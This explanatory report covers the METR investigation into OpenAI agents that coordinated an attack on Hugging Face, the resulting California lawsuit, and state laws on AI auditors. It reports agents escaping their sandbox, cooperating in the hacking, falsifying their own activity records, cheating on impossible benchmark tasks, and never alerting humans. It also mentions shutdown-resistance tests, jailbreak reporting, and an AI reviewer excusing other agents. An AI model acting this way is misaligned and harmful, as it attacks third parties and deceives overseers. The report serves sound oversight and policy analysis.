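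The three investigators had far too much material to read in six days. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and checked what they could by hand. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol, and nearly all the others had run on an unreleased research model.

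METR took no fee, which is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth about $400,000. The investigators used all of it for the investigation, so it was hardly a bribe. Valisure and Cisco paid for their own tests, but such work has become so expensive that a non-profit doing the same at OpenAI would have needed about $400,000 for less than a week's analysis. OpenAI also limited how fast the model could work, and raised that limit tenfold between the first visit and the last.

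### What the return visits corrected

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with the full contents of the message board, which arrived late on their last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions. On 3 August they sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen the whole attack, but offered to carry on without it if they could describe the gaps in their report. OpenAI accepted, saying the full data would take much longer to assemble.

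On the second visit, the investigators tested how complete their transcripts were. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Fifteen were about the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their data, so METR had been studying the attack without seeing most of it. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

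OpenAI then assembled 1,196 transcripts by searching for agents that had used the board. The investigators could understand this simple method, whereas the earlier transcripts had come from a search for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. They repeated their test on the third visit and matched 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in the data, so the true share is probably at least 95%. Some transcripts had gaps, so Wijk and colleagues estimated that the data covered a little over 90% of the activity itself.

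The fuller data changed the report considerably. The investigators found that at least 96 agents, about 7% of those in their data, had faked small parts of their own activity records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. All the examples they found were obvious trials, but they mattered because the transcripts were METR's main evidence. After the second visit, the investigators had still been very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. They now learned that a word they had taken for a stage in a joint project was the name of an agent that had given hundreds of assignments to others.

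OpenAI deserves some credit for repeating a check that had exposed the weakness of its own data, confirming the result, and inviting the investigators back. But it could have chosen not to. Under the original plan, METR would have had two days, and the public might have read a report based on a minority of the evidence. METR would probably have disclosed this, but it could not have warned readers about faked records that nobody had noticed.

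### What METR could not establish

OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. Nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. METR could not investigate the similar message boards that the agents had used during training since May, or the agents' continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. It also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. The seven questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents might have done something worse in other circumstances.

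OpenAI itself added the question of whether the ExploitGym tasks had contributed to the misbehaviour, and the answer was largely yes. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to break into in the required way, and agents given impossible tasks tend to look for ways to cheat. The finding is useful to anyone who designs such tests, but OpenAI would also have welcomed it, because other people had designed the benchmark.

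METR's investigators could not run the research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had shut it down after the incident and said that its own researchers could not use it either. METR could therefore study only records of the incident, and its explanation of the agents' motives rests on what they wrote at the time. By contrast, when Palisade reported that models resisted shutdown, Google DeepMind could change the instructions and see whether the behaviour disappeared.

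The investigators also list several mistakes by GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI system that read the transcripts for them. It overlooked a large amount of data while preparing an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to describe events from the point of view of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and GPT-5.6 Sol's description didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked for a second look, another copy of the model suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the plan.

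Wijk and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the model lied to them, although they noticed no instance of it. They argue that they could not have done the investigation in the time they had without AI, which is clearly right. Running another company's model on a sample of the transcripts would still have been a worthwhile check. Developers face the same difficulty in their daily work. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR and similar groups have told Congress that many leading companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing, or on instructions to keep those models in check.

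These limits affect some findings much more than others. Hundreds of agents certainly cooperated to attack Hugging Face, since their messages survive, OpenAI admits it, and Hugging Face's account of when the attack ended matches the transcripts. The figure of 700 is less certain because it comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's sorting of the transcripts, but only a very large error would change anyone's view of the incident. The least certain finding is that agents rarely tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated graders. The investigators warn that their searches could have missed stronger examples, and a model that makes excuses for other agents is a poor judge of whether they were deceptive.

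### OpenAI's influence on the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except METR's description of the scope and general terms of its work. OpenAI sent several rounds of comments and redactions during August, and the investigators also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. According to a statement on the report's first page, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the text notes it.

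Readers can therefore see most of the significant gaps. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The investigators also calculate that 7.5% of the agents' activity on the board was lost when their systems restarted. They believe the true figure is 3% to 4%, but OpenAI removed their reasons. The difference hardly affects the conclusions, but readers have to take the lower figure on trust.

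The effect of METR's own caution is harder to judge. In a footnote, Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and that they knew during the investigation that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this concern "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

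Readers can see a marked redaction, but not where investigators softened a criticism. The need for future access is more likely to affect how investigators describe a company than what they count. The investigators call the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thank OpenAI several times, and readers cannot tell how much of this they would have written if they had never needed to return. Policymakers would be safer relying on the report for what the agents did than for how well OpenAI behaved.

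The report still seems candid. Of 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. The investigators found that agents joined despite recognising that doing so was unethical and outside their task. They found three to six agents that briefly considered alerting a human, but none that did. METR would also have left out the footnote if it had wanted to hide its dependence on OpenAI.

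### Was it independent?

Some critics objected to calling the investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the report and METR needed OpenAI's goodwill for future access. They complained that OpenAI would get the good publicity of an outside investigation without the scrutiny. When California sued OpenAI in November, a company spokesman listed the publication of independent reports among the steps OpenAI had taken since the incident, according to Boone.

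METR was independent in the basic sense that its investigators did not work for OpenAI and OpenAI did not pay them. It did not fully meet the stricter conditions that Adan and colleagues propose, because OpenAI helped set the questions and could redact the answers. METR had disclosed nearly all the facts the critics relied on, so they were objecting to the label more than to the report. They were right that the word "independent" would mislead a busy official without further explanation.

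Others thought METR should have withdrawn publicly once it saw how narrow the scope was. That would have embarrassed OpenAI and might have won better terms for the next investigator, but the public would have been worse off in the short term. OpenAI published its own account of the incident on the same day as METR's, and without METR there would have been no outside reading of the transcripts to compare it with. METR also got much better data by staying and explaining in writing what was missing.

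The strongest complaint is that METR agreed not to examine why OpenAI failed to contain its agents or whether it could happen again, both of which the public needed to know. A good answer to the seven questions could easily give the impression that METR had investigated OpenAI itself rather than its agents.

### Other arrangements in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave evaluators more access later in the year. A six-member METR team has employee-like access at Anthropic. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four "embedded" assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those of METR's August investigation and its November assessment of Anthropic.

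| Arrangement | What the evaluators can see | What the company can do to their report |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, August | Records of one incident, over six days | Remove any non-public information |
| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic, November | Internal data, staff surveys and interviews, over 11 weeks | Remove non-public information, though METR may disclose whether its findings depend on what was removed |
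| Six METR staff at Anthropic, from October | Much of what an employee can see | Require narrow redactions, but not veto the report |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors, from November | What falls within the scope agreed with each | Remove confidential information and request delays |

OpenAI in August and Anthropic in November had similar rights to redact, but by METR's account, OpenAI removed little that mattered to the conclusions, while Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. The difference in subject matter probably explains this. Much of the Hugging Face story was already public by August, and OpenAI had good reason to appear open about it, whereas evidence of how Anthropic speeds up its research would be valuable to competitors. An official who wants to know how much is missing should therefore look for the evaluator's statement about redactions, because the contract shows only how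 much the company was allowed to remove.

Anthropic likened the six METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but not the same authority. They are at Anthropic by invitation, whereas a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave because it dislikes their findings. Still, permanent access should reduce one problem METR had at OpenAI, because investigators who are already inside can notice things nobody has asked them about and do not have to wait for the company to choose 80 transcripts.

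OpenAI's use of four assessors may also help, because if three criticise something and the fourth does not mention it, readers will know to ask why. But the company will also learn which assessors are easiest to work with, and it can decide whose agreement to renew. METR is now inside both companies, so much of what the public knows about them depends on one non-profit staying on good terms with each.

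### Working without access

Evaluators without special access can usually publish whatever they find, as Palisade and Mindgard did. But an outsider studying the Hugging Face attack would have had little material to work with. Apart from OpenAI's own account, the main source was Hugging Face's published technical timeline, which was good evidence about the break-in but could reveal little about what the agents had been planning beforehand.

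Access therefore matters most when the evidence exists only inside the company, which is also when the company has the most control over what an evaluator can publish. If a product is on general sale, an evaluator can reject bad terms and test it anyway, but METR did not have that option at OpenAI.

Outsiders, however, can ask whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, a question METR had agreed not to address, but getting an answer is difficult. On 3 August, while METR was still working on its report, Iowa's attorney general announced that 15 states were demanding transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that California's new law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the hack,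 so the states could not point to a general duty under that law to report such incidents.

### California's lawsuit

California had more power than METR or any other outsider. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls.

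The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. It wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. It also wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant per violation, Xinhua reports. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

Some of the state's facts appear to come from METR. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, the complaint cites around 1,200 agents on the message board and approximately 700 in the attack. Those are METR's figures, although OpenAI may have given the state the same numbers. The complaint's opening paragraphs do not mention METR and refer only to "hundreds" of agents and to further attacks that OpenAI "and third parties" have identified.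 If METR is the source, the state's allegations against OpenAI include an estimate that an OpenAI model produced by sorting transcripts. The exact number matters little to the case, since the state's argument would be the same with 500 agents.

METR's report gives much less support to the central allegations, because they concern the safeguards, monitoring and public promises that METR had agreed not to assess. The most useful passage for the state may be a footnote in which Wijk and colleagues say several researchers told them that the models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May. The footnote is consistent with the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of trouble in the weeks before the attack, but it does not show who at OpenAI knew about the boards at the time or what they did about them.

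California says it could not get this kind of information from OpenAI itself. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts", and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but allegedly refused to give details of all the incidents. Xinhua reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27.

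If this is accurate, three researchers with no legal powers obtained over a thousand unredacted transcripts in less than three weeks, while California's government obtained almost nothing of comparable value in nearly seven weeks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI because California asked about every incident, not just one, and a company that expects to be sued will be more careful about what it hands over. The description also comes from the side that is suing. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

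The lawsuit could make companies less willing to invite evaluators, a concern METR had when it drafted its report. A company's lawyers may well point out that anything it shows an evaluator could end up in a complaint. OpenAI showed no immediate sign of this, and announced its embedded assessors the same month. But voluntary access is most likely to disappear after the worst incidents, when the company has the most to lose.

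Getting evidence through a lawsuit is slow, and most of what OpenAI discloses may stay confidential for years. But a court can order the company to hand over records even if it objects to the questions. California could ask for the transcripts METR never saw, from after 13 July, when the agents were inside OpenAI's own systems.

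## How governments screen outside findings and certify evaluators

Most outside findings reach governments without either a company invitation, like the one METR had from OpenAI, or subpoenas, like California's. Officials can judge each finding when it arrives, as the FDA did when it examined Valisure's method and ran its own tests, or they can decide in advance which evaluators to trust and give most of their attention to those. The EU has written the first approach into law for one small group of experts, and several US states legislated on the second in 2026.

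### Criteria for sources no journal has reviewed

The writers of the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the science that governments commissioned, had to decide which unreviewed work to cite. In their interim edition of May 2024 they acknowledged that much of their evidence had not been through peer review, and listed signs of a good source:

- it makes an original contribution;
- it engages with earlier research and represents it accurately;
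- it discusses possible objections in good faith;
- it explains its methods and the reasons for choosing them;
- it states its limitations clearly;
- it has influenced other scientists.

An official can check most of these criteria by reading the paper, and the criteria would screen out a post with three screenshots and no model version. But they mostly measure how carefully someone has written up the work, and the retracted Lancet paper on hydroxychloroquine would have done well on several of them.

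Influence is the weakest sign, because false results can also be influential, as the ivermectin preprint was. The list also leaves out replication and outside access to the underlying records. These omissions matter more for a minister with only one report than for a survey, where a doubtful paper appears alongside others that contradict it.

### What the British and American institutes say

AISI and CAISI are the obvious places for a government to send a finding it cannot assess itself. Both have described their own testing in some detail, but in its account of its first year, AISI does not say where outsiders should send results, how long a check would take, or what it would accept as confirmation. CAISI's published evaluations omit the same information.

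However, CAISI did reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores before testing V4 Pro. An institute could do the same with a hobbyist's claim. If it can reproduce the original result, it knows that any later disagreement comes from what it changed.

CAISI and AISI also deal mainly with companies. In 2025 the US Commerce Department described CAISI as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. That year AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre encouraged developers to consider programmes that invite outsiders to report ways round a model's safeguards. The advice is sensible, but the reports go to the company, which may not want to hear them. A petition to the FDA, by contrast, goes on a public docket, and the agency has to answer it.

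### The EU's qualified alert

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, provides a more formal route through a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts. The panel advises the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. Under Article 90, it may send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the Act's conditions for being classified as a systemic risk, a classification that brings extra duties for its developer.

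The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the relevant facts, explain why the panel is concerned, and include anything else the panel thinks relevant, such as information it gathered itself. The Act does not require the evidence to be peer-reviewed or the panel to prove that anyone has been harmed.

An alert does not restrict a model by itself. It lets the Commission use powers that become more intrusive as the evidence improves.

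| Step | What it takes | What the Commission can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified alert | Reason to suspect a risk, with the facts set out | Start assessing the matter, after informing the member states' AI board |
| Request for information | A stated legal basis and purpose | Require documents and test results from the developer |
| Evaluation | Too little information from the developer, or a systemic risk to investigate | Test the model, with independent experts if it wishes, through access that can extend to source code |
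| Mitigation | Serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, after an evaluation | Ask the developer to reduce the risk |

The Commission may also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. Its enforcement powers over these models began in August 2026, and it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU process is close to how the FDA handled ranitidine, except mainly that anyone can petition the FDA, while only the EU's scientific panel can issue a qualified alert. Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate right to complain about its developer. A hobbyist with an alarming transcript would have to interest a panel member or write to the AI Office as an ordinary citizen, with no assurance that anyone would read the letter.

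Letting only experts raise alerts should keep out most of the noise. It probably also favours findings from people the experts already know, and a hobbyist is less likely than an established laboratory to know any of these experts.

### Where a hobbyist's report can go

Suppose a hobbyist finds a prompt that gets a popular chatbot to give detailed help with a dangerous experiment. The hobbyist should report it first to the developer, which can fix the fault fastest. This works only if someone reads the report, which Mindgard could not count on at Doctronic.

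American states have begun to offer another route. California's 2025 law on advanced AI lets companies and the public report "potential critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Governor's Office, 2025). Illinois will have a similar system under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Reports there need only include the date, a short plain description, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

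The third of these would stop the hobbyist. In Illinois a critical safety incident means one of four things: someone dies or is injured after unauthorised access to a model's weights; a catastrophic risk materialises; a developer loses control of a model and someone dies or is injured; or a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The fourth excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. So a dangerous answer that has not hurt anyone does not qualify, and neither would most of what red-teamers look for.

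Officials in Illinois "shall" review incident reports from developers but only "may" review those from the public, so even a public report that qualifies may go unread. From 2029 they must publish a yearly summary with the incidents anonymised. Because the reports themselves are exempt from freedom of information requests, someone who files one might never learn what happened to it.

There are decent reasons for this. An emergency agency that had to investigate every odd chatbot answer would have time for little else, and some reports will contain instructions that nobody should publish. But the resulting system is built for disasters and has no official place for a warning like Valisure's, about a fault that had not visibly harmed anyone.

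### What a good flaw report contains

Officials can still look at such a report if it reaches them some other way, and it is much easier to check if it is well written. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form with fields for the exact system and version, the time of the test, a description of the behaviour with enough context to reproduce it, the developer's policy that the behaviour seems to break, and an estimate of how severe and how common the problem is.

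The most important detail in a hobbyist's report is how often the problem occurs, and it is also the detail hobbyists are most likely to leave out. A reporter who writes "it worked on 6 of 40 attempts, all on 3 November, with a new conversation each time" gives an official a claim to test. If the official gets 7 successes in 40 attempts, the claim has held up. If the official gets none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a true rate of 15% would produce no successes in only about one of every 670 sets of 40 attempts (0.85⁴⁰). The developer may have changed the model in the meantime, or the hobbyist may have counted generously.

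The form borrows from computer security, where researchers have reported software flaws for decades. They customarily tell the vendor privately, allow time for a repair, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. A public catalogue numbers each flaw so that everyone can refer to the same one, and government agencies help when several vendors share a flaw or a vendor does not reply. Mindgard published 40 days after first contacting Doctronic, which is quick by Project Zero's standard, though Doctronic had given it no reason to think waiting would help.

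The comparison with software is imperfect. An exploit for a software flaw usually works every time on the affected version, and the vendor can remove the flaw with a patch. A jailbreak may work on one attempt in ten, and if the developer trains the model to refuse that wording, a different wording may still succeed. People also agree that an attacker should not be able to read a stranger's files, but disagree about whether a chatbot should explain lock-picking. An official handling AI reports therefore has to decide what counts as a flaw before judging whether a report describes one.

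Several companies' models may also share the weakness, since a jailbreak written for one model often works on others. Longpre and colleagues want a central body to receive each report once and send it to every affected developer.

### Public red-teaming events

Organisers have twice tried to collect hobbyists' findings on a large scale at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. In August 2023, with White House support, more than 2,000 people attacked eight companies' chatbots. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of challenges, such as extracting a hidden credit card number or getting the model to produce a false statement (one student got it to answer that 9 plus 10 is 21).

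The event produced thousands of examples of models breaking their own rules, and showed that people with no special training could find them. It was less useful as a measurement. Participants chose their challenges, and some tried many times, so the success rate is a poor guide to ordinary use. The organisers also did not publish their full analysis until the following year, when the companies already had newer models.

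The 2024 event worked more like the reporting system that Longpre and colleagues describe. *To Err Is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 hackers tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. To win a bounty, a hacker had to show that the model's published documentation was wrong or incomplete, so one bad answer was not enough. A panel from the institute's safety programme judged the claims. Requiring a claim about the model in general encourages repeated tests, and the documentation gives the judges a standard to apply. But the institute was judging reports about its own product. That was probably harmless with a research model and small prizes, but it would be a poor arrangement for a commercial model about to go on sale.

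### Terms of service and safe harbour

Many people who could write a good report do not try, because terms of service typically forbid bypassing a model's safeguards. A tester who does so may lose their account, and with it the ability to show that the fault is still there. Lawyers also worry about US laws against computer hacking and bypassing digital locks. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law on digital locks, partly because it thought most of the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their own services.

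*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises to people who test their models in good faith and follow their disclosure rules. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue them. Under the technical safe harbour, it would promise not to close their accounts for the testing, or at least to let an independent reviewer overturn a closure. Hundreds of researchers signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

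The legal promise is fairly easy to make and has a precedent in computer security. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But that policy does not bind companies, and it is unclear how far it covers someone testing whether a chatbot gives biased or medically dangerous advice.

The technical promise is harder because a company watching its servers cannot easily tell a researcher who asks about nerve agents from someone who plans to use them. If everyone who claimed to be doing research kept their account, malicious users would make the same claim. Universities or non-profits could vouch for researchers beforehand, but this brings back the problem of deciding who gets in. Alternatively, the company could be allowed to suspend a tester's account but required to restore it once the tester files a proper report. That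 seems the better default for hobbyists, with advance approval for anyone who wants to test the most dangerous subjects.

The two laws on AI auditors that California passed in September 2026 contain no safe harbour. They deal with evaluators hired by clients, which excludes hobbyists.

### California's register and verification organisations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two AI auditing laws on 9 September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and Senate Bill 813 lets auditors apply for a higher status, "independent verification organisation". The state's Government Operations Agency will run both schemes.

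According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open the register by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor supplies a business name, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard procedure, including the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. Auditors don't have to pass an exam, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement.

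The duties that come with registration are more demanding:

- An auditor must not take on a client if a financial, business or other tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It must not audit a system or process that it designed, built or ran for the client.
- It must not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
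- Individual auditors must not seek or accept a job with the client while the audit is going on.
- Each report must describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the evidence or access.

The last of these would be valuable in almost any evaluation, and METR did it voluntarily at OpenAI.

Senate Bill 813 does not require AI developers to hire a verification organisation. The law takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess an AI system's risks, employs people with enough technical skill, manages conflicts of interest, and is free of the assessed company's control. An organisation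 may charge that company market rates but may not let the payment depend on the result. It must also report each year on its methods and on funding changes relevant to its independence.

Legislators removed a large incentive for developers to seek certification. One early version of the law would have given developers of certified models a defence against lawsuits over injuries those models caused. A later version reduced this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, a court may treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive. Developers now have less reason to seek an audit, but also less reason to shop for a lenient one. This was probably the right choice, given how little anyone can yet certify about a model's safety.

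### Which evaluations the California laws cover

Both laws define a covered audit narrowly, as an audit of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* overstates AB 1405's reach when it says that the bill prohibits any unregistered person from conducting an AI audit. Cisco's 50 prompts, Palisade's shutdown tests and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack examined what AI systems did, so on a plain reading none was a covered audit.

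An earlier draft of SB 813 might well have covered a security firm that tested a chatbot for a client, because it defined a covered audit as one that assessed whether a model met the minimum safety or security requirements of state law. The July version also had a new state commission writing safety standards for models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The final law has working groups advise the agency instead.

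The narrow definition protects small evaluators, but it also limits what an official can learn from registration. A registered auditor may be excellent at checking that a company followed its own safety procedures but have no experience testing models. According to Xinhua, the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California would set its own standards while national and international ones were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the bills were a first step towards a system with more required audits. The Assure Act, proposed within three months, would create such a system and extend the state's AI rules to more companies, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

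### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois requires audits but does not register auditors, the opposite of California's approach. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must hire an outside auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first meet these conditions, whichever is later.

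The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the part of the law that requires it to write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Because the company writes the plan and decides what level of capability counts as dangerous, it could pass by faithfully following a weak plan. The auditor must also examine the company's internal controls, list significant departures from the law's requirements, and recommend improvements. The audit does not test the model, so officials should not read a clean report as evidence that the model is safe.

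To ensure independence, neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must show competence, including experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. The company must give the auditor access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but may require the auditor to read the material on site without taking notes.

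Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. It also sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency agency. If these officials ask for access to the report, the company may still redact it. Those who enforce the law may therefore see little more than the public does, even though the audit is meant to inform them. California's attorney general faced much the same problem with OpenAI.

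A company that breaks the law can be fined as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million after that, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. These fines are small for a company with revenue above $500 million, so the published report may put more pressure on it than they do.

### Massachusetts and the federal proposals

Massachusetts may go further than Illinois and have outsiders test the models themselves. Section 164, which the state Senate added to an economic development bill it passed in July, would have independent evaluators test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The tests would take place every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*, which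 also reports that Anthropic disagrees with other large technology companies about the proposal.

The House version of the bill has no such section, and negotiators from both chambers have been trying to reconcile the two versions since 30 July. If the chambers have not passed a common text by 5 January 2027, the bill dies with the session. In early December the House budget chief said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills still in negotiation, but his Senate counterpart was optimistic.

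| | California | Illinois | Massachusetts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Law | In negotiation between the two chambers |
| What the outsider examines | Controls and processes needed to comply with state law | Whether the company complied with its risk-planning duties | The models themselves, for catastrophic risk |
| Must the developer hire one? | No | Yes, every year | Yes, every four months |
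| Does the state register evaluators? | Yes, for covered audits | No | Not settled |
| Next date | Criteria by 1 January 2028, register by 1 January 2029 | Audits from 1 January 2028 | Lapses after 5 January 2027 |

Four months fits the pace at which developers replace their models much better than a year does, but it would be demanding. Active Site took more than a year to prepare and run its laboratory trial, so evaluators on this schedule would have to rely mostly on quicker tests. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build tests that reliably measure what their designers want.

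In June 2026, Anthropic published a proposed federal framework that would require developers of advanced AI to work regularly with at least one qualified independent evaluator. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, the evaluator could have no financial interest in the developer. It would have access to the company's most capable models and the full version of its latest risk report, and would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the report's main claims and whether the redactions were appropriate. It would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish what it liked, including complaints about how the company had treated it. This would be an improvement on METR's work with OpenAI, where METR had less freedom.

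Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that would not require evaluators to have a licence, and Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The lack of a licence was only one of their objections, and it is less of a flaw than it may seem. Licensing would let the government strike off bad evaluators, but there is no agreed test yet of whether an AI evaluator is any good, so a licensing board would probably judge applicants by their size, their paperwork and how well known they are. The greater danger without licensing is that the developer picks a friendly evaluator, which a government could prevent by choosing the evaluator itself.

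Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a different solution in 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers to submit advanced systems to a testing programme in the Department of Energy, so officials would not have to trust a private evaluator. The bill will lapse if this Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.

A federal law would not necessarily displace the Illinois law. Illinois lets a company comply by following federal rules instead, but only if those rules require independent audits at least about as strict as the state's. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws directly, and the company has said it will rewrite that part.

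### AI Assurance Levels

Registers and licences apply to evaluators, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes assigning each audit one of four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels require more time and access and less reliance on the company's word. At the highest, checks would be continuous and thorough enough to catch a company that was actively trying to deceive its auditors. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. It acknowledges that nobody yet has the technical means to carry out the highest.

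Such a label could help officials distinguish between investigations that they could not tell apart by the evaluator's name alone. METR's six days at OpenAI would probably rank near the bottom of the scale because the investigators depended on OpenAI for their transcripts. A longer investigation by the same people, with access to the company's systems, would rank higher. Officials could also use the scale to see what they would need to request for more certainty.

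The scale of audit levels could mislead in two ways. The levels describe how much confidence an audit can provide, not whether its findings are favorable, so a company could truthfully advertise a level-two audit that had found serious problems. The scale also assumes access that only the developer can grant. Palisade had no such access, but anyone can rerun its shutdown tests, which makes them more convincing on their narrow subject than many audits with privileged access would be.

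Officials would still need somewhere to find these audits. The central body that Longpre and colleagues propose for flaw reports could also collect evaluations and record each one's method, model version, access terms and any later replication. An official who looked up Palisade's result there would have found Google DeepMind's reanalysis beside it. The body would need funding for staff and would have to keep the most dangerous entries private. Developers are the obvious source of funding, but they should not control which evaluations are included.

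### Reliability against exclusion and capture

Certifying evaluators would mainly save officials from having to investigate an evaluator's finances and competence each time. Rules against auditing one's own work or accepting payment that depends on the result remove some of the worst conflicts of interest with little effort. They would also help honest evaluators refuse improper requests from clients by pointing to the rule.

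Certification would have done less to prevent the errors in earlier cases. Valisure's laboratory was accredited, and it still heated the tablets. The MIT students had no financial stake in their result, and their exercise lacked a control group, which registration would not have provided. Surgisphere is the best case for certification because an inspector might have asked to see the hospital contracts, although a careful journal editor might also have asked for them.

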